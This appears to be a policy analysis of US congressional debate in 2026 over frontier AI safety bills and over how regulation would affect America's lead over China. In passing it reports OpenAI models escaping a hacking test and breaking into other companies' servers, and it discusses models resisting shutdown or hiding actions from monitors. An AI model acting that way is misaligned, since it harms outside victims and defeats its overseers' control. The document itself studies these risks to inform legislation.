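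Congress could reduce the risk by funding enough examiners and setting deadlines. The FDA already aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application for filing. Most of the years Sacks complained about are spent on clinical trials before that point. But ten months would be a very long wait for an AI company that releases several models a year. Sacks's argument is good against copying the FDA's pace but weaker against testing itself.

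His objection also does not apply to most of what Congress was being asked to pass. According to Roll Call, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish frameworks that explain, among other things, whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. By published accounts, neither it nor the AI Kill Switch Act would make developers wait for a license for every new model. The objection applies better to the model reviews in the Sanders-Casar bill, and would apply in part to the Trump administration's voluntary security review if companies came to treat it as compulsory.

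### A halt, a hasty rule and fifty state laws

Politicians used the competitiveness argument against three different things, and it is much stronger against some than others. It is strongest against a halt to development. If Chinese developers keep working, a halt that binds only American companies shortens the American lead by up to a month for every month it lasts. The Sanders-Casar pause had no end date, so nobody could predict how much of the lead would be lost. Its supporters have to show either that the danger outweighs that loss or that China would agree to stop too.

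The argument is weaker against rules in general, because some rules are more burdensome than others. A duty to report serious incidents takes some lawyers' and engineers' time, but it doesn't stop anyone from training a model. An audit is a greater burden, and an approval requirement is greater still. Johnson did not discuss these differences. He said on September 14 that legislatures tend to respond to problems with "red tape and hyper regulation," which is a reason to read a bill carefully before voting on it. Trump also objected to extreme cases, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy."

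Vance took a milder position than Trump. He told reporters on September 14 that Americans should not be "scared of anything" about AI, but also that the administration was concerned and wanted to regulate the technology smartly. He was wary of companies that begged the government for rules, which felt to him "like a bit of a Trojan horse." His position would be consistent with a narrow law, provided that the companies did not write it.

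The competitiveness argument supports federal legislation when it is directed at state laws. Rep. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, said in March that companies could not "have a framework for 50 different states and really survive," as quoted in NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, also preferred federal standards and complained that the country was not treating the race with China as seriously as China was. If differing state laws are already slowing American companies, every month without a federal law that displaces them helps China, which is a reason to bring Congress back quickly. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills that Liccardo and his co-signers wanted Congress to take up, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

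### From no moratorium to no session

On CNN, Johnson said the country should resist "Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium," according to Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. His wording implies that an emergency session would lead to a moratorium. But the letter from Liccardo and his colleagues asked for safeguards, and its examples did not include a halt. Sanders did want a halt, but as Speaker, Johnson could have recalled members to debate audits and incident reports while keeping the Sanders-Casar bill off the schedule.

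In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview that same day, Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, says that Congress "should get together and at least have a conversation," but adds, "I'm not saying a moratorium." He did not think Johnson needed to worry about Congress doing too much, since not acting was "kind of all they do."

A more reasonable argument for connecting the two is that a House that meets because members fear a catastrophe is under pressure to pass something, and leaders may find it hard to keep the rules modest under public scrutiny. If Johnson feared a repeat of the PATRIOT Act, he had reason to. But House leaders themselves replaced the committee's compromise in 2001, and Johnson would have been the leader making that decision in September 2026.

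Johnson also gave another reason, which fits his conduct better than the moratorium does. He told NBC on September 13 that he would recall the House and schedule a vote "if we had a solution." Nichols (2026) reported in *Johnson's mega-meeting* that Johnson was still arguing two weeks later that lawmakers had nothing ready to pass. On this view, an emergency session would be pointless regardless of competition with China. Trahan disagreed, saying that proposals were ready and only the will was missing. Both were partly right. Members had introduced several complete bills, but it was unclear whether any had the votes to pass, and a session would have been one way to find out.

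### Reasons that do not depend on China

Johnson doubted that Congress knew enough to regulate AI. He called it "obviously less qualified" than the people building AI and said that the companies had no consensus on what the guardrails should be. Congress also knows less about drugs and aircraft than the people who make them, so it sets goals and leaves the technical decisions to expert agencies. But a new agency takes time to set up, and one started in the fall of 2026 would have had to hire its experts away from the companies it regulated. Lack of expertise is therefore a better objection to detailed rules than to a short law that requires companies to tell the government what they know.

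Time was another obstacle. Barrasso cited the Senate's tight schedule and other legislative priorities, which did limit that chamber. In the House, though, the lack of time was largely Johnson's choice.

Speaker Mike Johnson made the strongest of these arguments on September 29, after a meeting with Trump and industry leaders at the White House. He said the technology changes so fast that much of what Congress's working groups produced in 2024 is already obsolete (Speaker Mike Johnson's office, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). Biden's 2023 executive order supports his point. It required reports on models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers then found they could make a model much more capable by letting it compute for longer while answering, and the threshold did not count that computing. Trump could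 cancel the order on his own, but if Congress had put the threshold in a statute, it would have needed another statute to remove it.

Congress can avoid that trap by letting an agency update the threshold. If rapid change is a reason not to legislate now, it will be just as good a reason in January 2027 or in 2030, because the technology will probably keep changing while Congress studies it. Treated as a permanent objection, it would rule out any AI law. It makes more sense as a reason to favor broad duties over technical details when drafting one.

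Sen. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who rejected Trump's description of the alarm as a hoax, proposed another way to avoid poor rules. He wanted the industry to start something like a Manhattan Project to work out rules for regulating itself, and Congress could then "codify some of them." Lawmakers would get rules that engineers had already tried, but the companies would decide which rules were available to codify and how long to spend developing them.

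At the White House meeting, the companies took a first step of this kind by signing a voluntary accord that calls for strong internal controls and both internal and external review. Johnson had said on September 15 that "you need independent auditors" and transparency, so the accord matched what he wanted in substance. It also weakened one of his reasons for waiting, the industry's lack of consensus, since he now praised the "great agreement in the room." Congress could have begun turning those commitments into law at once, but Johnson said it would keep "steady hands at the wheel" and deliberate further.

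Trump's argument rested on powers that the government already had. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote on September 14. The claim has some basis in existing law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to break into other people's computers. The administration had also acted against an AI company without a new law. According to Business Standard, the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk.

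However, these powers do little about the failure that worried the members who wrote to Johnson. The computer crime law generally requires proof that someone acted knowingly or intentionally, which would be hard to show against a developer that did not know its agents were breaking into Hugging Face. The trade commission usually acts after a company has done something wrong. Officials have to learn that a model is dangerous before they can ban it for that reason, and no general federal law required OpenAI or its competitors to test their models for danger or report the results.

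## Lawmakers and bills that cross party lines

Some Republicans did not share Johnson and Trump's position. Josh Hawley and Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 to require testing of AI systems. On July 23, 2026, House members introduced two more bills with sponsors from both parties, and by September John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating another with Amy Klobuchar. None of the four reached a floor vote that month.

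### What divided the Republicans

Hawley distrusts AI companies. In a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he argued that AI on its makers' terms would enrich a few of them at the expense of working people. His bill counts harm to competition and to "healthy labor markets" as AI incidents, along with loss of control. It also requires the Energy Department to draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization," an unusual phrase in a Republican bill. He and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

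Steve Bannon, Trump's former White House strategist, has made similar arguments outside Congress. He has warned that AI will wipe out entry-level jobs for young people. In October 2025 he signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it. On September 15, he appeared at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington, which also featured Bernie Sanders, Roll Call reported.

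Jay Obernolte, John Thune and Ted Cruz worry more about bad rules than about the companies, and they want a narrow national standard. Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI and founded a video game company, said Congress had to keep up with the technology "without undermining American innovation." Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* also quotes him promising developers "clear rules of the road." Cruz had long wanted a federal standard to replace state AI laws, and the bill he was negotiating with Thune would block some of them.

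Thune answered the competitiveness argument on September 14, one day after Johnson said an emergency session would mean losing the AI race. He told reporters that Congress could guard against the gravest threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race," according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quotes him as saying that guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me."

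Thom Tillis wanted companies to write rules that Congress could later codify. He thought the industry understood the technology best, but he also wanted "a consequence" for companies that broke the rules, which only a law can reliably provide. His position was fairly close to Obernolte's bill, which also has developers write their own safety plans. Under the bill, a federal official would set minimum requirements for those plans within 180 days, whereas Tillis named no deadline.

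John Kennedy did not trust the government to control an AI shutdown switch. His bill would require a way to shut AI systems down but would leave companies in control of it. He said any other kind of AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*).

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, after a draft in June. The bill grew out of a broader framework called the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill at the start (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). According to a report carried by ArcaMax, Trahan said the June draft would address AI's challenges "without smothering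 American innovation." Johnson used almost the same words in September to argue against overregulation.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models would have to publish a report on each new model's uses, limits and risk assessments by the day of its release. They would also have to report serious safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

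Larger developers, those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework. It would explain how the company decides whether a model is too risky to release or use internally. An outside auditor would check compliance with the framework each year. The company would have to register, which requires a form and a fee, and normally every three months send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models.

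For companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, the bill would add a review by a federally licensed independent verification organization. This organization would assess whether a company's framework is good enough, in addition to the annual audit of whether the company followed it. It would report at least every six months and have access to unredacted records.

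Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Because the bill compares risks with benefits, a company that expects its model to cure diseases could defend a risk that would be unacceptable in a less useful product. Developers choose and pay their verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the government would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to fall short, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

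#### Emergency orders

The bill allows the Secretary of Commerce to issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk," which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." But a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so this definition gives the Secretary more discretion than the word "imminent" suggests.

The procedure restrains the Secretary more than the definition does. The Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a full finding, without notice if there was no time to give it, but the order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would need written reasons and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The developer could get a hearing inside the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. But courts could block a provisional order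 only on constitutional grounds, so a mistaken order could hold up a model for about six weeks before a judge considered the evidence for the order.

The bill would also limit the President, because its orders would be the only way for the executive branch to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In June, the Commerce Department temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models through export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Under the bill, officials who feared a catastrophe would have to meet its deadlines and explain their actions to Congress within three days. Republicans who dislike government control therefore have a reason to prefer the bill to the existing powers, which Trump said were sufficient.

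#### Weak points in the design

The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold counts fine-tuning and other later training but, like the one in Biden's order, does not count the computing a model does while answering. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

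Another criticism is the title of a post on the online forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill creates the position of Under Secretary but authorizes no money for staff, and the registration fees would cover only the cost of registration. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to complete three sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

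Many of the bill's main duties would take effect only months after signing. If Trump had signed it on September 30, 2026, the government would have had until late March 2027 to open a channel for incident reports. Companies would have had until September 30, 2027, to publish their frameworks, and verification would have started later still. The emergency orders and the public reports on newly released models would have applied at once. The delays in the other duties weaken the case for an emergency session to pass this bill, although passing it later would push back those dates too.

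### A kill switch and a federal testing program

Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Moran wanted AI to keep advancing but said stewardship meant "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build," as quoted in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer powerful AI systems to others and earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down, and would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. A company could ask the department to reconsider but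 would have to obey in the meantime or pay up to $20 million a day.

In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors describe a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm." Under the bill's text, however, the department could act only after an incident had occurred, even if nobody was hurt. Qualifying incidents include a system interfering with a lawful order to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or committing an unintended act that kills ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage.

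The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold. As rents fall, the same money buys more computing, so the bill would gradually stop covering models of a given size. The department could correct this in its annual update of the definition. A harder problem is that once a company has published a model's weights, a kill switch cannot shut down the copies on other people's machines.

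Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) has the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold but no minimum revenue. Developers would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. A company that refused could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

The bill sets no passing score, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that did badly in the tests. That makes it less restrictive than the approval system that David Sacks compared to the Department of Motor Vehicles. Developers could still have to wait in a queue if the department running the program decided that they had not taken part until testing was finished. The text leaves this open. The bill's main purpose is to gather evidence. Within 360 days, the department would have to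 recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "to put a little more process around it." Trump had signed an order in June asking companies to let the government examine models' hacking capabilities up to 30 days before a wide release. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has drafted a broader AI bill, and her office's contents list for it includes section headings that match Hawley's testing program.

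The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and it can test models in secret for dangerous knowledge. Trahan said her bill would instead put responsibility in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it." Secrecy makes sense for tests that might reveal how to build a weapon, but it would make it harder for outsiders to judge the quality of the tests.

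### The bill without a text

Thune and Klobuchar were building on legislation they had moved through committee in the previous Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that a bipartisan Senate bill might arrive as early as the following week. Five days later, the negotiators had not released a bill.

Lawmakers were considering a "duty of care," according to Reuters. The Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test products. Lawmakers were also debating what role federal courts should have when the government wanted to block a model it considered unsafe. A duty of care stays relevant longer than a computing threshold because reasonable precautions can change with the technology. But companies would not know exactly what the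 law required until an official or a judge decided what was reasonable.

| Bill and lead sponsors | Who is covered | Main duty | Emergency powers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties for larger companies | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | Commerce can suspend or restrict a model: 45 days at first, then renewable 90-day orders | In House committees; 11 cosponsors in mid-November |
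| AI Kill Switch Act: Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Companies earning at least $500 million from AI systems that took over $100 million of computing | Ability to shut systems down | Homeland Security can order measures up to a shutdown after an incident | Introduced; no floor vote; Lieu still promoting it in November |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whatever their revenue | Participation in Energy Department testing | None | In the Senate Commerce Committee; no floor vote |
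| Thune (R)–Klobuchar (D) proposal | Not settled in September | Reasonable steps to prevent harm, under discussion | Blocking unsafe models, with a role for courts, under discussion | Missing from Crowell & Moring's November account of frontier safety bills |

### A model leaves its test environment

Suppose a developer the size of OpenAI is testing a model's hacking skills. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its engineers discover that the model has reached the internet and entered another company's servers. Assume that nobody is in physical danger, and that all three published bills are law with their rules in force.

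Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report to the Under Secretary. A "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a model. The bill does not define loss of control, but a model breaking into a stranger's servers is a clear case. The bill's exception for evaluations applies only to incidents in which a model deceives its developer, so it would not matter that this incident began as a test. If the incident threatened someone's life, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The Secretary could issue a provisional order the same day, but only if the model posed a catastrophic risk, and one break-in might not meet that standard.

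These deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. OpenAI took roughly a week to notice its models' attack, so the government might not have heard about it until ten days after it began. The bill would require companies to explain how they identify and respond to incidents but sets no time limit for noticing one.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the developer 15 days to report the episode, if it had to report at all. The bill excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing," meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's dangerous behavior. The developer could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test. The government could answer that the test ended when the model left its controlled environment. That is the more sensible reading, but the text doesn't settle the matter. If the developer won, it would not have to report, and the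 department could not order a shutdown. The printed text is stamped July 13, so Lieu and Moran had probably settled this wording before they knew what OpenAI's models had done.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would set no deadline. The Energy Department could demand the model's weights and details of its training, but it would have to find out about the escape some other way. Under the Thune-Klobuchar proposal as Reuters described it, an official would likewise have to know enough to ask for proof of reasonable care.

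None of the published bills would require the developer to warn the company whose servers the model had entered. The FRONTIER Act would keep reports confidential, though state attorneys general could ask to receive them. The victim needs the warning most urgently, and that duty would be easy to add to any of the bills.

### Why none reached the floor in September

To get votes on their bills, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders to bring theirs up, Lieu promoted his in public, and Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent for his on September 16. The House left that day, so Kennedy's bill could have passed only the Senate.

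The most basic problem was that Congress had no single bill that enough members would support. Members had proposed oversight by three different departments. A FRONTIER Act supporter who wanted private verifiers might object to government auditors, and Kennedy's version of a kill switch left out the government orders in Lieu's version. Members also kept making new proposals. WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* describes a bill from Republican Sens. Katie Britt and James Lankford and Democratic Sens. Chris Coons and Brian Schatz that would require AI companies to disclose their safeguards, with the Federal Trade Commission enforcing the requirement. Reps. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were starting a caucus to work on its own federal framework, although Subramanyam already sponsored the FRONTIER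 Act.

Committee jurisdiction made it harder to choose among the bills. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. The AI Kill Switch Act would amend the law that governs the Department of Homeland Security, so another committee has a stake in it. In the Senate, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill was before the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Cruz, was busy with Thune's bill.

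Cruz said his committee was working toward a possible markup but asked, "do we get bipartisan agreement?" Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had given feedback but was not part of the negotiations at that point. She opposed a light-touch approach and wanted independent testing. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that she later published a separate framework on catastrophic risks. Thune could have bypassed the committee, but without Cantwell he would have had trouble finding the Democrats he needed for 60 votes.

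Lawmakers had little time to solve these problems. The House had only the week of September 14, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and the Senate had about two weeks more. If a senator objects, the Senate usually has to vote to end debate twice, once on taking up a bill and once on the bill itself, which can take a week or more. Thune might have passed a bill in time if he had a finished text on September 14, but he had almost no chance if it still had to be negotiated.

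Trump's opposition made leaders less willing to pursue a bill. Reuters concluded that even a bill that passed Congress was unlikely to become law, because he had suggested that he would not sign new rules. Republican senators who supported one would have been voting against their President's position weeks before an election, for a bill that might never become law. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their party's policy lunch on September 15, a week after Coxon's resignation.

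Don Beyer's complaint about congressional leaders fits the House better than the Senate. Johnson could have held a vote on the FRONTIER Act but declined to. Thune controlled the Senate's schedule and wanted a law, but he had no text to bring to the floor. He told reporters on September 15 that he did not know whether his own bill would get "any traction."

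## Would quick regulation cost the United States its lead over China?

The reporting duties, audits and short tests that Congress was considering in September 2026 would probably have reduced the United States' lead over China only slightly, though a year-long halt could have erased it. The effect of any rule depends on how large the lead is, how long the rule delays developers, whether it delays their research or only their releases, and how fast Chinese developers advance in the meantime. Researchers and government evaluators have measured some of these factors.

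### How large the lead was

Evaluators usually measure the lead in months. They find the older American model that a new Chinese model roughly matches and count the time between the two releases. Their estimates differ because they use different tests and different rules for what counts as a match.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single index. From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American ones on this index by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

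In May 2026, Epoch AI published a smaller figure for the gap, an average of four months since January, but it compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This roughly approximates a comparison between Chinese and American models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open, but OpenAI has also released an open model and Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed.

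The four-month figure also depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI reran its index many times on resampled scores and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the reruns. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. A third calculation gives about seven months, because open models were 8 points behind on average and Epoch found elsewhere that frontier models' scores rise 14 points a year.

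The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a wider gap that spring, placing DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. On its ability scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

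In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have prepared their models for. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, although their scores on public mathematics tests were nearly equal.

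CAISI found a smaller gap in July, when it tested GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability. In cyber skills it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result on cyber skills alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the 7-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack over many steps. On those networks, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. AISI warns against applying its results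 to other abilities.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, and how it compares with American models depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the next day that the model had beaten the best Anthropic and OpenAI models at building the visible parts of websites and apps. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading American models. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, against 28.5 for the leaders. It scored 32 percent on a test of exploiting software flaws, while the leaders averaged about 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The two agencies ran only a few tests and did not convert the gap into months.

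| Evaluator | Models tested | Abilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average; range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, Chinese or not | General | 4 months on average; 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General and cyber | About 6 months overall; about 4 on cyber |
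| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber | Well behind; no figure in months |

Press reports sometimes give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's annual AI Index. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent and called that the lowest on record, though Stanford's April figure was already lower. These percentages don't measure the lead in time, so they can't be used to estimate how much of that lead a delay would use up. On Epoch's index, where leading models scored between 150 and 160 that spring, an 8-point gap is about 5 percent but more than half a year of progress.

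Most of the likely errors make the lead look smaller than it is. Developers of open models may tune them to well-known tests, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. American companies also withhold some of their best models, so outside evaluators cannot score them. Other errors may exaggerate the lead. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did little to improve their performance on its tests, and outside hosts sometimes run Chinese models badly.

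The lead seems to have grown again in the fall. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July but ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October estimate that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber skills. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the overall gap might reach nine months as Chinese companies lost access to American chips and found it harder to copy American models.

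Four to eight months is therefore a fair range for the lead in released models during most of 2026. That is small enough to lose, as Johnson's argument requires, but far longer than the few weeks of delay that most of the proposed duties could cause.

### What rules cost in money and time

California and the European Union already regulate frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

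Few public figures show what these laws cost developers, but the companies' release dates are public. Epoch AI lists three major OpenAI models released between February 5 and April 23, 2026, and three from Anthropic between February 5 and April 16, all after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had released its previous two in November and December. Neither company visibly slowed down. This is evidence against a large delay, but a small one is possible, since nobody knows what the companies would have released without the law. Several developers also already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so they had less to change than the text of the law suggests. The European evidence is even weaker, because the European Commission could not fine developers of these models until August 2026.

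The best-known official estimate of compliance costs covers a different kind of product from frontier models. In 2021 the European Commission expected a typical "high-risk" AI system, such as software for screening job applicants, to sell for about €170,000 and cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance. Checking compliance might add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to roughly 5 to 9 percent of the price. The forecast predates the EU's AI Act, and a frontier model costs thousands of times as much to build.

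As a rough calculation, suppose the FRONTIER Act required a frontier developer to hire 30 extra employees at $500,000 a year each and spend $5 million a year on outside audits. That would cost $20 million a year, or $60 million over three years. The total would equal 6 percent of AI spending for a company that just met the act's threshold of $1 billion over three years, and 0.6 percent for one that had spent $10 billion. These requirements would barely slow the companies leading the race with China, but they might discourage a smaller American competitor.

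Delaying a release for testing can cost a company far more than paperwork. Suppose a company's annual revenue rate climbs steadily from $30 billion to $60 billion over a year, entirely because of new models. It would earn $45 billion that year. If every release came a month later, the rate would be $2.5 billion lower at any given time, and the company would earn about $42.5 billion. The $2.5 billion loss is an upper limit, since in practice some growth comes from finding new customers for existing models. But it explains why companies that accept disclosure rules might still oppose a mandatory wait.

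Government testers have completed at least one model assessment within a month. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after Z.ai released the model. The two agencies published preliminary results on Kimi K3 in seven days, but covered only cyber skills. Both models were already public, so the testers did not have to negotiate access with the developer or decide whether the model was safe to release. Either step could take longer than the tests. The evidence supports a 30-day deadline for a limited set of tests if the agency has enough staff.

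A test can also put American companies at a disadvantage if it applies only to them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review covers certain closed models and apparently leaves out open ones, including most leading Chinese models. Congress could make testing fairer to American developers by requiring the same test for any powerful model offered in the United States.

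### A month's test and a six-month halt

A rule that delays a release does not necessarily delay research. While a government agency tests a finished model, the developer can keep using it internally, including to write code for the next one. In July 2024, for example, Meta withheld from the EU its models that handle both images and text, blaming unpredictable regulation, but kept developing them in the United States.

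Suppose the American lead is four months and an American company finishes a model on January 1. Without a rule, it releases the model that day, and a Chinese company releases an equally good one on May 1. If a rule requires a 30-day test first, the American release moves to about February 1, three months before the Chinese one. The gap between releases stays at three months even if every later American model has to pass the same test, and the American company is still four months ahead in development.

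A halt in development works differently. If American companies have a four-month lead and stop improving their models for six months while Chinese companies keep their usual pace, the Chinese companies will be two months ahead when the halt ends. In general, the American lead after a halt is *L* − *rH*, where *L* is the lead in months at the start, *H* is the length of the halt in months, and *r* is the speed of Chinese progress during the halt as a share of its normal speed.

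| American lead before a six-month halt | Chinese developers keep their pace | They slow to three-quarters | They slow to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months behind | Half a month behind | 1 month ahead |
| 6 months | Level | 1.5 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| 8 months | 2 months ahead | 3.5 months ahead | 5 months ahead |

Chinese developers might well slow down, because some of their progress appears to come from distillation, which here means training their own models on the answers of American ones. The Korea Times reports that the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese companies on September 8 of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. If the accusation is right, a halt in the United States would eventually leave Chinese companies with no better models to copy. But they could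 keep learning from existing American models for months, so they might slow down only as they caught up.

Copying also changes the effect of a 30-day test, because a Chinese company that needs access to the American model cannot start learning from it until its release. The test would then delay both companies by a month and leave the gap between their releases at four months.

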